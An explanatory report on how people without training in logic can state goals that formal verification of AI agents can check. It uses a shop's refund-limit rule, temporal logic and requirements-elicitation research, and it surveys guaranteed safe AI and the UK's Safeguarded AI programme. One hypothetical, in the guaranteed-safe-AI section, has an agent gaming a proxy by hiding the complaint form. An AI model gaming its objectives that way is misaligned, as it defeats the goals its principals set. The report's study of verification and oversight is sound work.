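# Can people without formal training specify goals that formal verification of AI can check?

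## What a proof about an AI system establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that every behaviour of a system meets a written rule, called the specification. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and for software in which a fault can have serious consequences, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Researchers now also apply it to AI systems, particularly agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as looking up an order or sending a payment. A specification is formal when its language has an exact mathematical meaning, so that any given behaviour either meets the rule or breaks it.

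Proof is the strongest of several ways to check software against a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) compares it with testing and runtime checks. Testing covers only a finite number of inputs. Runtime checks monitor each execution of the live program, but they catch an error only once it happens. A proof covers all possible inputs in advance, but it requires somebody to write a fuller specification first, and the people whose goals an AI system should serve, its principals, mostly have no training in logic.

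### The three inputs

A proof of this kind starts from a model (a mathematical description of the system), assumptions about the system's surroundings, and the specification. The prover, a person or a program, builds an argument that no behaviour of the model breaks the specification as long as the assumptions hold. A small separate program, the proof checker, then checks each step of the argument.

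A recent result shows how detailed a proof's model and specification can be. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the formal model described each program as compiled code for RISC-V, an open processor design, running as a single thread on a mathematical stand-in for the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. Inputs had to be smaller than 64 megabytes. The specification required the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (touching memory it should not) or a failed internal check. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where existing tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs don't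 cover a 70-megabyte file, a program with two threads, or a library function that returns the wrong answer without an error.

A proof about an AI system holds only for a particular model, under particular assumptions, and for a particular specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with "formally verifying X properties of Y". Keles points out that people must still trust the definitions, the model and the prover, and that even well-regarded verified systems have had bugs.

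### Zave and Jackson's formula

In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a specification relates to what a customer wants. Zave traces the mature version of their account to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They distinguish the machine, which is the computer and software to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will judge the machine's effects. Customers care about the environment. The machine interacts with it only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena in *The meaning of requirements* (1997). For example, a customer for a lift wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the control software cannot observe the car. It can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor in the shaft.

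This gives three statements:

- **R**, the requirement, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to hold.
- **W**, the domain assumptions, are conditions that hold in the environment whatever the machine does. (W is for "world". Jackson writes E, and some textbooks write D.)
- **S**, the specification, is a condition on the shared phenomena alone, which the machine must bring about.

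The formula that connects them is

W, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means "entail": R follows by logic from W and S, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson insists on entailment here. The weaker statement "if W and S then R" could itself be one more claim about the environment, and somebody would then have to find out whether it was true.

Whether the lift stops level with the floor depends largely on W. Jackson assumes that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. Software that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch short, which is level enough. If the car instead coasts for 12 inches, it stops almost four inches too high, even though the software is the same and the proof about when it cuts the motor is still correct.

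A wrong assumption can have worse consequences than that. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives a simplified aircraft example, also from Jackson. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software can't sense this directly, but sensors on the wheels send pulses as the wheels turn. The specification therefore tells the software to enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel pulses are on. The requirement follows logically from this specification and two assumptions. The first is that the pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning, and the second is that the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

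The second assumption is false. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane overshot the runway and caught fire. Two people died. Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed. Still, software that satisfied S would have behaved this way, and a proof that it satisfied S would have been correct.

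An engineer who distrusts an assumption can sometimes redesign the system so that it no longer depends on that assumption. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) give the example of a crossroads in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. A traffic light that never shows green in both directions prevents collisions only if drivers obey it and their cars work. Steel walls that rise out of the road on red would remove the need for obedient drivers, although the walls would still need power and working hardware. The authors advise going through the assumptions one at a time and weighing how likely each is to fail against how bad the failure would be.

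The formula also separates two tasks that people often confuse. Verification is the proof that a system meets its specification. Validation is the check that the specification matches what its principal meant, which verification assumes. Easterbrook splits each into two questions. The verification questions are whether the program, running on a particular computer, satisfies S, and whether S, given W, satisfies R. The validation questions are whether anyone has found and understood all the requirements that matter, and whether anyone has done the same for all the relevant facts about the surroundings. If somebody writes everything down precisely enough, the verification questions have objective answers that a machine could in principle work out. Easterbrook argues that validation is different because two people can disagree about what is true of the world or what they want from it.

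### Rules about order in time

Many of the rules people want for an agent require one thing to happen before another, or forbid something from ever happening. Temporal logic is the branch of logic for such statements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, each paired with the state of affairs just before it. A safety property is then a temporal-logic formula built from basic conditions, such as "the door is locked", that a checker can test directly at each step. The resulting sequence is called a trace, and it either satisfies the formula or does not. Most of what follows needs only four operators.

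| Operator | Reading | A trace satisfies it when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds at every step | "G locked": locked, locked, locked |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at one step at least | "F delivered": packed, sent, delivered |
| p U q | p until q | q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it | "wait U green": wait, wait, green |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q holds, or p holds at every step | "wait W green": wait, wait, wait |

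The last two differ in one respect. Under "until", the awaited event has to come. Under "weak until" it need never come, provided that p goes on holding. The trace "wait, wait, wait" therefore satisfies the weak version and breaks the strong one. Neither operator restricts p once q has arrived. (The letter W is an unlucky coincidence. Between two conditions it means weak until; next to S and R it means the domain assumptions.)

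Jackson holds that a specification must reduce to two kinds of sentence, commands and prohibitions. Both can be written by combining operators, with → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". A command requires the machine to bring about an event e before a deadline if a condition c holds, which is written G(c → F e) with a deadline attached to the F. A prohibition forbids the machine from letting e happen while c holds, which is written G(c → ¬e). Because an agent's plan ends, an "eventually" must come true by the last step, or the trace fails.

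### From a wish to a running system

Take a shop that lets an AI agent deal with complaints. The owner writes one rule for it:

> The agent must not refund more than $200 until a manager has approved.

The sentence is ambiguous, but clear enough to show the stages between a person and an assured system.

1. The **wish** is whatever the owner has in mind, perhaps a fear of fraud or of one expensive mistake.
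2. The **statement** is the English sentence.
3. The **formula** is a version of the sentence in temporal logic, built from basic conditions such as "a manager has approved".
4. The **checked model** is the mathematical description of the agent and its tools for which a prover shows that the formula holds.
5. The **deployed system** is the software that runs in the shop, with a real payment service, real logins and real staff.

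A proof shows that the checked model satisfies the formula. Every other link between the owner's wish and the AI system needs another kind of support. Elicitation is finding out what people want, which turns a wish into a statement. Formalisation is translating that statement from plain language into logic, by hand or by machine. The formula is faithful if it allows and forbids exactly what the owner meant it to.

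Engineers have to make sure that a formal model matches the deployed system, because a proof about the model can hold even when it doesn't. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of one part of Etcd, a widely used database program. That part implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned more or less the model printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the actual code. To address this problem, engineers can derive the model from the code by a mechanical translation, or run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.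 Keles describes a third approach, the one behind the 123 libraries, which is to prove facts about the compiled program itself and so avoid modelling the programming language.

No comparable remedy exists for the first two links, because what the formula has to match is in somebody's head.

### Whose goals these are

That person may be a householder who wants the heating off whenever a window is open, the owner of the shop with the refund limit, or a bank compliance officer who knows the regulations clause by clause and needs an agent to follow them. A patient may want a care assistant to give medicine reminders but tell the family nothing without permission. This report calls all of them non-experts because they have no training in formal logic or in writing specifications, though most know a great deal about their own work or lives.

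Some of that knowledge belongs in W, and a logician may not have it. Easterbrook describes a lock that opens for a valid password. It protects an office where people keep their passwords to themselves, but it fails in a care home where the residents share passwords because they can't remember them. Anyone who works in the care home could have pointed this out.

### Why the question presses now

For decades, proving software correct took so much work that the question of what a proof establishes had little practical importance. The usual point of comparison is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) of 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of program, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible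 at a much larger scale* (2026) also says formal verification was rare because it required years of expert effort, which most projects could not spare.

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries took a few weeks and, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, run to 180 million lines. They are not directly comparable to the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification demands for every input, while the library proofs rule out crashes and similar errors. Still, it is hard to dispute that proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Language models suit this work because, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, their nonsense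 does little harm when the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

No such checker exists for a specification. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling, and Dantas and colleagues also name specification as the bottleneck for agents. The library project largely avoided this problem because, EconoTimes reports, Anthropic took its specifications from existing tests. Almost everyone wants software not to crash, so nobody had to ask people what they wanted. But a $200 limit on refunds is a rule somebody chose, and a prover cannot derive it from the code.

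The difficulty, according to Lahiri, is that the user is the only oracle, or independent source of right answers, for a specification. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants every repeated number gone and expects 1, 3, 4. Either version makes a good formal specification, and a machine could write a program for either one and prove it correct, but it would still have to ask the user which list they wanted.

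## Choosing goals that can be put into logic

A checker can use a user's answer only if the checker can determine, at each step, whether each basic condition in the formula is true. So the first decision about a goal is whether its author can state it in terms of conditions the checker can observe.

### Four goals, from easy to hard

| Goal | Formula | What has to supply the truth of the conditions |
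|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than $200 at once | G(refund → amount ≤ 200) | The agent's request to the payment service, which contains the amount |
| Open a customer's record only after the customer logs in | ¬open W logged-in | The agent's action log and the login service |
| Stop for pedestrians | G(pedestrian ahead → F stopped), with a deadline | A speed sensor, a camera, and a program that recognises pedestrians |
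| Do not harm my customers | G ¬harmed | A definition of harm, and a model of what happens to customers after the agent acts |

The refund limit is among the easiest goals to put into logic. An agent makes a refund through a tool call, a structured request to the payment service with a field for the amount. A checker between the agent and the service can read that field before any money moves. The owner still has to pick the right condition, because an agent that refunds $150 twice on the same order never breaks the formula in the table. To cap the total, the owner needs the condition "all refunds on this order, including this one, come to at most $200", which can be checked using data from the order database.

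Dantas and colleagues give a typical rule about order, that authentication must come before access to data. The weak until operator suits this rule because it doesn't require anyone to log in. But the restriction ends at the first login. If "logged in" means that any customer has logged in, one login allows access to everybody's records, so the conditions have to refer to the same customer. The login service can also confirm only that somebody typed a valid password. In Easterbrook's care home, where residents share passwords, the formula could hold even though the wrong person read the record.

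The pedestrian formula is no harder to write than the others, but one of its basic conditions has no precise definition. A camera frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody can write down which lists show a pedestrian. A better recognition program would not solve this, because proving it correct would require the same definition.

The fourth goal concerns what happens after the agent has acted. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a rule against causing harm needs formal definitions of both harm and causation. Theorists have proposed both, but "harm" remains vague, and in borderline cases people disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on facts far outside the conversation. A weaker rule could forbid only advice that the AI itself "believes" to be harmful,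 but checking it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of the model, which is also hard.

### Whether anybody has decided

A checker may observe everything relevant and still have nothing to check, because nobody has decided what should happen. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that formalises and verifies systems for clients, argues that this is the normal case. According to the essay, the most useful specifications are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, encapsulated (they describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings), broadly agreed, and stable when the system changes. Web browsers and word processors lack specifications like this, but compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have them, and these are the success stories of formal verification.

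The essay's main evidence is Galois's attempt to formalise the PDF document format, a project that took several years and was done for DARPA, the US defence research agency. PDF has a well-maintained standard and a huge number of example files. But when a file won't open, people blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each slightly differently. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as good or bad. Its final specification matched neither the behaviour of real PDF readers nor what its own engineers thought was correct.

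Clients were no more certain about their own systems. When asked whether a specification should allow some behaviour, a typical client had never thought about the situation, and the follow-up question raised another they hadn't considered. These clients were organisations considering formal verification, so a householder or shop owner has probably thought about such cases even less.

This is one firm's experience, and it mostly concerns specifications of whole systems. Galois accepts that most systems obey some formal specification in their core functions, and that even a test case is a useful partial specification. The refund limit needs much less specification than PDF did. It has a clear boundary at the tool call, one person is entitled to set it, and it still applies if the language model changes. "Do not harm my customers" has no such boundary, and there is no agreement on what counts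 as harm. Better sensors would not solve either problem.

### What a learned detector adds

An engineer can sometimes avoid defining a pedestrian by stating a rule for the whole car. Dalrymple and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by their co-author Sanjit Seshia, observe that people may be able to formalise the safety of a self-driving car even when they cannot formalise the correctness of its object detector. For example, the rule "keep a safe distance from anything in the road" depends on distances and speeds, which radar can measure, and does not mention pedestrians. But this is a different goal, and a car that obeyed it might brake for a drifting plastic bag and drive straight past somebody waiting at a crossing.

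The alternative is to let a trained network supply the condition. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications with ordinary logic at the top and neural components underneath, which link human concepts to physical states. The formula then contains the condition "the detector reports a pedestrian", and a proof can show that the car stops whenever that condition is true. We still have to assume that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever one is there. This assumption belongs in W, like the one about the wheels at Warsaw, but here everybody knows in advance that it is sometimes false.

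A recent system gives some idea of the gain and the cost. Verifiers for neural networks answer narrow numerical questions, such as whether a network's output could change if every pixel changed by a small amount. Somebody testing a bird classifier might instead want to know whether it still works when something covers the bird's beak, which is in a different place in every photograph. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, turn such plain-language requests into questions that existing verifiers accept:

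1. A language model picks out the object ("bird beak") and one of nine operations, such as removing it or adding noise.
2. An off-the-shelf detector draws a box around the object in one particular photograph.
3. The user approves the box. If the user rejects it, the process stops with the answer "unknown".
4. A program writes the formal query: for every image x′ that results from altering the box in photograph x, N(x′) = N(x), where N is the classifier.
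5. The verifier proves this or returns a counterexample, an altered image to which the classifier gives a different label.

The researchers judged the results by hand. The language models identified the right object in 85% to 98% of requests and the right operation in 95% to 100%. The detector did much worse. Its best single setting found the right part of the bird 55% of the time. At least one setting succeeded in 83% of cases, but somebody would have to pick out the successful one. On a table of credit applicants, where every feature already has its own column, the system found the right feature every time. (The 55% is no estimate for pedestrians, who are easier to find than beaks and for whom a car maker would train a special detector.)

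The detector makes it possible to verify goals that mention a "beak", a word nobody has defined in pixels, but the user has to trust the language model and the detector as well as the verifier. If the detector draws the box around a wing, the proof is still valid but applies to the wing. The approval step addresses this well, because a person who knows no logic can see whether a box surrounds a beak. But it works for only one photograph at a time, and nobody could approve a box for every frame a car's camera will record. Elboher and colleagues did not test the system with users.

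The approval step also doesn't check the formula. The request was for the classifier to label the bird correctly, but the query only requires the label to stay the same. This classifier labels about 75% of photographs correctly, so some proofs could show only that a wrong label doesn't change. Similarly, in the researchers' credit example, "applicants younger than 50" becomes "age ≤ 50", which includes people who are exactly 50.

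### Proofs about outcomes in the world

For goals like the fourth, the most ambitious proposal is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described it in a 2024 paper. The approach has three components. A world model predicts what the AI's outputs will lead to, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Without a world model, a rule can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs, so it can't be about outcomes.

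Any such guarantee is relative to the world model, and the paper gives a simple calculation of how much errors in the model weaken it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Someone also has to establish ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work on learned models whose error could be measured.

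Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which is none at all, to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The refund limit fits Level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. Level 4 is logic with learned detectors, and a full account of harm would belong near the top. One way to write a lower-level specification is to use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with harm, such as complaints. They warn that proxies tend to fail once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an agent told to reduce complaints could hide the complaint form. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. They also discuss learning the goal from data about people, but most kinds of data fit several different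 goals equally well, no matter how much data there is.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software of NASA's Perseverance lander would not fail through its own bugs, but this did not prove that the lander would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Harm is even harder to model than a landing. Researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do. In 2022 the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. It isn't even clear what to model for misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context.

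Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. She argues that researchers can guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. This rule is a good example of a conservative substitute, since it would also forbid some useful gene therapies. It also shows the limits of such substitutes, because it does not cover DNA that somebody inserts directly into a cell with gene-editing tools, an example Dickson mentions.

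Ammann also describes a design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from an advanced one. The verifier then only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that everything the advanced controller does is safe. A shop could similarly require that staff be able to reverse any action by the agent within 24 hours, which is much easier to check than whether each action was wise.

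The two sides hardly disagree about chatbots. Ammann thinks natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, and doubts that the approach suits problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. So even its defenders do not offer the shop owner a formal version of "do not harm my customers" for an agent that talks to them. The two sides still disagree about whether narrower rules would cover the dangers that matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

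The main funding programme for these ideas has moved towards easier specifications. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first and Ammann leads now. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the work because it expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the same abilities soon, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It has since dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before.

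ARIA says it chose cybersecurity for its urgency and faster feedback. The choice also brings the programme closer to the microkernels and cryptographic software that Galois lists as natural subjects for specification. People still have to state their goals, however, and Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme therefore includes work on helping people to state their goals and audit the formal versions. One of its teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

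### Rules that leave people out

A specification of human values would be long as well as vague. Length makes proof harder because any two concerns may interact, and a proof has to deal with each interaction. Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Engineers who verify large systems sometimes avoid this problem by proving a simpler statement about a larger system. For example, the theorems about compiled code for the 123 libraries don't need a definition of the programming language.

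Something similar might work for AI alignment. The top-level specification would not mention people, and the AI would build its own models of them to pursue some simpler goal. One argument for this is that life can be described at many levels, from cells to whole societies, and it is not obvious that a specification should start with individual humans. But somebody has to find the simpler goal. Software has one because users care about what a program does and not about its programming language. The shop owner cares about the customers themselves, so a specification that left them out would need a separate argument that they would be all right.

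### A test for each goal

A principal can sort most goals without knowing any logic. Start by writing down every condition that the goal depends on, and then:

1. Name what will report each condition, such as a field in a request, a log, a sensor, a detector or a member of staff.
2. Give the same record of events to two people who know the work, and ask each of them whether the condition was true. If they disagree, it needs a clearer definition.
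3. Find out how often the reports are wrong, and what an error would cost.
4. Look for a case that obeys the rule but defeats its purpose, and a case that breaks the rule but that nobody would mind.

| Decision | When it fits | Example | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the goal formally | Every condition has a reliable enough source, and people agree on what counts | "Heating off whenever a window is open", with a contact sensor on each window | A faulty sensor |
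| Replace it with a narrower rule | Only part of the goal passes the test | "Tell the family nothing without the patient's permission" becomes "send nothing to a family member's address until the patient's permission is on record" | What the care assistant says aloud while the family is in the room |
| Leave it to other kinds of assurance | Nobody can find conditions that capture the goal | "Give customers good advice", with tests before launch, staff who read samples of conversations, and an easy way to complain | The whole goal |

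A broad goal usually needs more than one of these. For "do not harm my customers", the owner could specify the refund limit and the login rule formally, add a narrower rule that staff can reverse the agent's actions for a day afterward, and have people review the advice it gives. The owner should keep the original sentence next to the formal rules, because a proof that the agent obeys both formal rules is no evidence that its advice is harmless.

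## Asking people what they want

Sorting goals this way only helps with goals that somebody has stated. The shop owner has stated a refund limit, but probably has other goals that are still unstated because nobody asked about them or because they seemed too obvious.

### Why a proof cannot reveal a missing rule

Suppose the owner assumes that a refund goes back to the card that paid for the order, but nobody writes this down. The prover receives the $200 limit, R₁, and shows that W, S ⊢ R₁. Because the card rule, R₂, is not part of the problem, the proof is still valid if the agent sends $180 to a stranger's card.

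An agent may produce any trace that no rule in its specification excludes, so leaving out a rule makes the specification easier to satisfy, and every system satisfies an empty one. A prover can detect that the agent breaks a written rule, and a solver, a program that works out whether several formulas can be true together, can detect that two written rules conflict. Neither can detect that a rule is missing, because a specification that omits the card rule by mistake is identical to one written for an owner who doesn't care where refunds go. Only the shop's owner knows whether the omission was a mistake.

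### How often requirements go unsaid

Professional software teams have the same trouble. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) analyses answers from 228 companies in ten countries to NaPiRE, a series of surveys about what goes wrong when companies work out what a system should do. One representative of each company chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and said which of them had been a major cause of project failure.

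| Problem | Companies that chose it | Of those, how many blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication with the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract to pin down | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |

Hidden requirements were the most common complaint, but companies that had trouble with communication or changing goals were more likely to blame those problems for a failure. Respondents most often said requirements stayed hidden because the people gathering them lacked training or experience, but each made up only about 9% of the reported causes. Time pressure and missing completeness checks came up less often.

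These opinions come from an anonymous survey of companies that build software, not their customers. They also concern whole products, which have far more requirements than a refund agent. But a shop owner who sets up an agent alone has nobody whose job is to ask what the owner wants.

### Knowledge that nobody thinks to mention

Some requirements stay hidden because the person who could state them doesn't realise that they matter. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) calls this tacit knowledge, which it defines as relevant knowledge that a customer has but, for whatever reason, does not pass on. One interviewee, an art historian, wanted software to help match paintings to artists. The historian did not mention that many of the interesting pictures in the specialist archives existed only on paper until the analyst asked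 whether they were .jpg or .tiff files.

Other gaps arise because nobody in the interview knows about a requirement. In an interview about a smart lift, neither the customer nor the analyst thought of safety certification. More questions to the same customer would not have helped, so somebody had to consult the regulations or another person.

Ferrari and his co-authors noticed that an interviewer's confusion often led to tacit knowledge. Ferrari held 34 practice interviews with 7 software engineers and 11 experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy, who all brought their own ideas for new systems. He marked 232 passages that he could not understand, that had several plausible meanings, or that he had at first misunderstood. By the team's own count, clearing these up revealed something the interviewee had not said in more than 90% of cases. With the field experts, 61% of the passages led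 to unstated facts about their field, which belong in W, and only 15% to unstated requirements. With the software engineers, 59% led to unstated requirements.

A physician in the study wanted software to predict skin diseases from symptoms, so that family doctors would make fewer unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. Later he mentioned patients who had received antihistamines when they needed antibiotics. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the main aim was to help family doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. His first goal had been clear, but a system could have met it while missing the severe cases.

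Ferrari and colleagues say this was not a rigorous empirical study, and they developed their categories from the same interviews they then counted. Even so, their advice that a confused interviewer should say so and not guess is easy to follow. Having somebody else listen to the recording also helps. In *Interview Review*, preliminary work by Ferrari, Gnesi and colleagues (2017), reviewers found ambiguities that the interviewing analysts had missed in 46% of cases.

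### Which ways of asking work

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments on ways of getting information from people. Interviews, preferably structured ones with prepared questions, appeared to be among the most effective. Popular alternatives such as card sorting (grouping cards that name things in a person's work), ranking, and thinking aloud while doing a task tended to do worse. *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos) added 13 studies to the original 30 and again favoured interviews. Laddering, in which the interviewer arranges a person's answers into a hierarchy, was nearly as effective but is harder to do.

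The evidence is weaker than 43 studies might suggest. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, count 43 techniques and 50 outcome measures in the original 30 studies, so too few results were comparable for a standard meta-analysis. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the experiments had generally not been replicated. Some of the studies also come from marketing research or from attempts to put experts' knowledge into software. A technique that brings out more information on average could still miss a crucial rule.

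*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) notes that structured interviews can keep new ideas from coming up, while unstructured ones risk neglecting important topics. A sensible compromise is to fix the list of topics but let the interviewer follow up on any answer.

It is unclear how much the interviewer's experience matters. Davis and colleagues found no apparent effect. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2024), which tested 98 people, found that the effect depends on whether the interviewer is familiar with the subject matter.

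Beginners make many mistakes when they interview people about what a system should do. In *Teaching Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues put 110 master's students into 28 teams and gave each team 15 minutes to interview a researcher playing a business owner. Although the students had already had a lecture, an online course and a practice workshop, 21 teams asked vague questions, such as "What are your expectations?", 19 ended without summarising what they had heard, and 12 failed to find out who else had a stake in the system. A second group of 138 students held three interviews per team, with feedback in between, and did not improve overall. Other training may work better. *SaPeer and ReverseSaPeer* (Ferrari, 2020) reports that a method based on role-playing significantly reduced mistakes in a quasi-experiment.

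### An interview, step by step

Most of these mistakes are easy to avoid with a script. Bano and colleagues also cite research in which analysts who encouraged concrete examples were more likely to produce satisfactory requirements. For the refund agent, an interview could go like this:

1. **Find out who else to ask.** "Who handles complaints now? Who has to clear up when one goes wrong?"
2. **Start with a real event.** "Tell me about the last complaint that cost you more than $200." This brings out facts about the shop that the owner would not think to list.
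3. **Ask for the purpose.** "What would go wrong without the limit?" If the answer is fraud, the owner may need different rules than if the answer is expensive mistakes.
4. **Change one detail at a time.** "What if it were $201? What if the customer had been with you for ten years? What if the product had injured somebody?" If an answer changes, the interviewer has found an exception that the owner had not stated.
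5. **Ask what must never happen.** "You come back from a week's holiday and switch the agent off at once. What did it do?" Then ask whether it would still be wrong if a customer, or a manager, had told the agent to do it. Each answer is a candidate for a prohibition, G ¬e.
6. **Ask what must happen however busy the shop is.** Prohibitions alone are satisfied by an agent that does nothing.
7. **Read the answers back**, and ask what is missing or wrong.

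The fifth question would probably have uncovered the rule about cards, since sending money to a stranger would make an owner switch the agent off. But people answer such questions from memory and imagination, so they will mostly mention disasters they have already seen or heard about.

### Obstacle analysis

A more systematic way to find missing cases is to assume that a goal has failed and work out how. Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed this method, obstacle analysis, for software requirements in the late 1990s. In the notation used earlier, a condition O is an obstacle to a requirement R if W, O ⊢ ¬R and O is consistent with W. In other words, O would defeat the goal, and nothing we know about the world rules it out. The procedure has five steps:

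1. State the goal as a condition on the world.
2. Negate it.
3. Ask how the negation could come about, and keep asking "how?" until each answer is an event that somebody could observe or prevent.
4. Drop the answers that cannot happen, and judge how likely and how harmful the rest are.
5. For each remaining obstacle, add a rule, weaken the goal, arrange a fallback, or accept the risk in writing.

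The refund rule serves at least two goals. One is that no complaint costs the shop more than $200 unless a manager has judged that the customer deserves it. The other, which the owner never mentioned, is that customers get the money they are owed within a reasonable time. Negating both gives a list like this:

| How a goal could fail | Question for the owner | Rule that might follow |
|---|---|---|
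| A customer gets $600 back through the bank (a chargeback), and the agent then refunds part of the same order | Should the agent pay anything once there is a dispute? | No refund on an order with a chargeback unless the bank has rejected it |
| The agent sends a $400 replacement instead of money | Does the limit cover goods and store credit? | The limit applies to the total value given on an order |
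| A customer writes "your manager already agreed to this" | What counts as approval? | Only a manager's entry in the shop's own system, for this order and this amount |
| The only manager is ill for a week | Who decides then, and how soon? | If a request has waited one working day, ask the deputy and tell the customer |

The absent manager example shows what a proof can miss. A natural formula for the original rule is "no refund above $200, weak until approved", which the agent can obey while a customer waits for months. The strong until would not help, because it requires that approval eventually come, and no software can make a sick manager approve something. The agent can only ask somebody else, so the specification has to require that.

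The bank can take $600 from the shop through a chargeback without any action by the agent, so no rule for the agent could guarantee the first goal as stated. The owner has to weaken that goal to cover only what the agent pays out, and find another way to deal with disputes.

Obstacle analysis needs a goal to start from, so the broader interview has to come first. An owner who has never considered customers' privacy is unlikely to think of it by negating a refund limit. The results also depend on what the participants know. Somebody who has never worked with card payments may not think of chargebacks, but the person who does the shop's accounts will.

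### Language models as interviewers

Most shops will not hire an analyst, so a language model may be the only interviewer available. Researchers have tried using models to ask people questions and to suggest what they left out.

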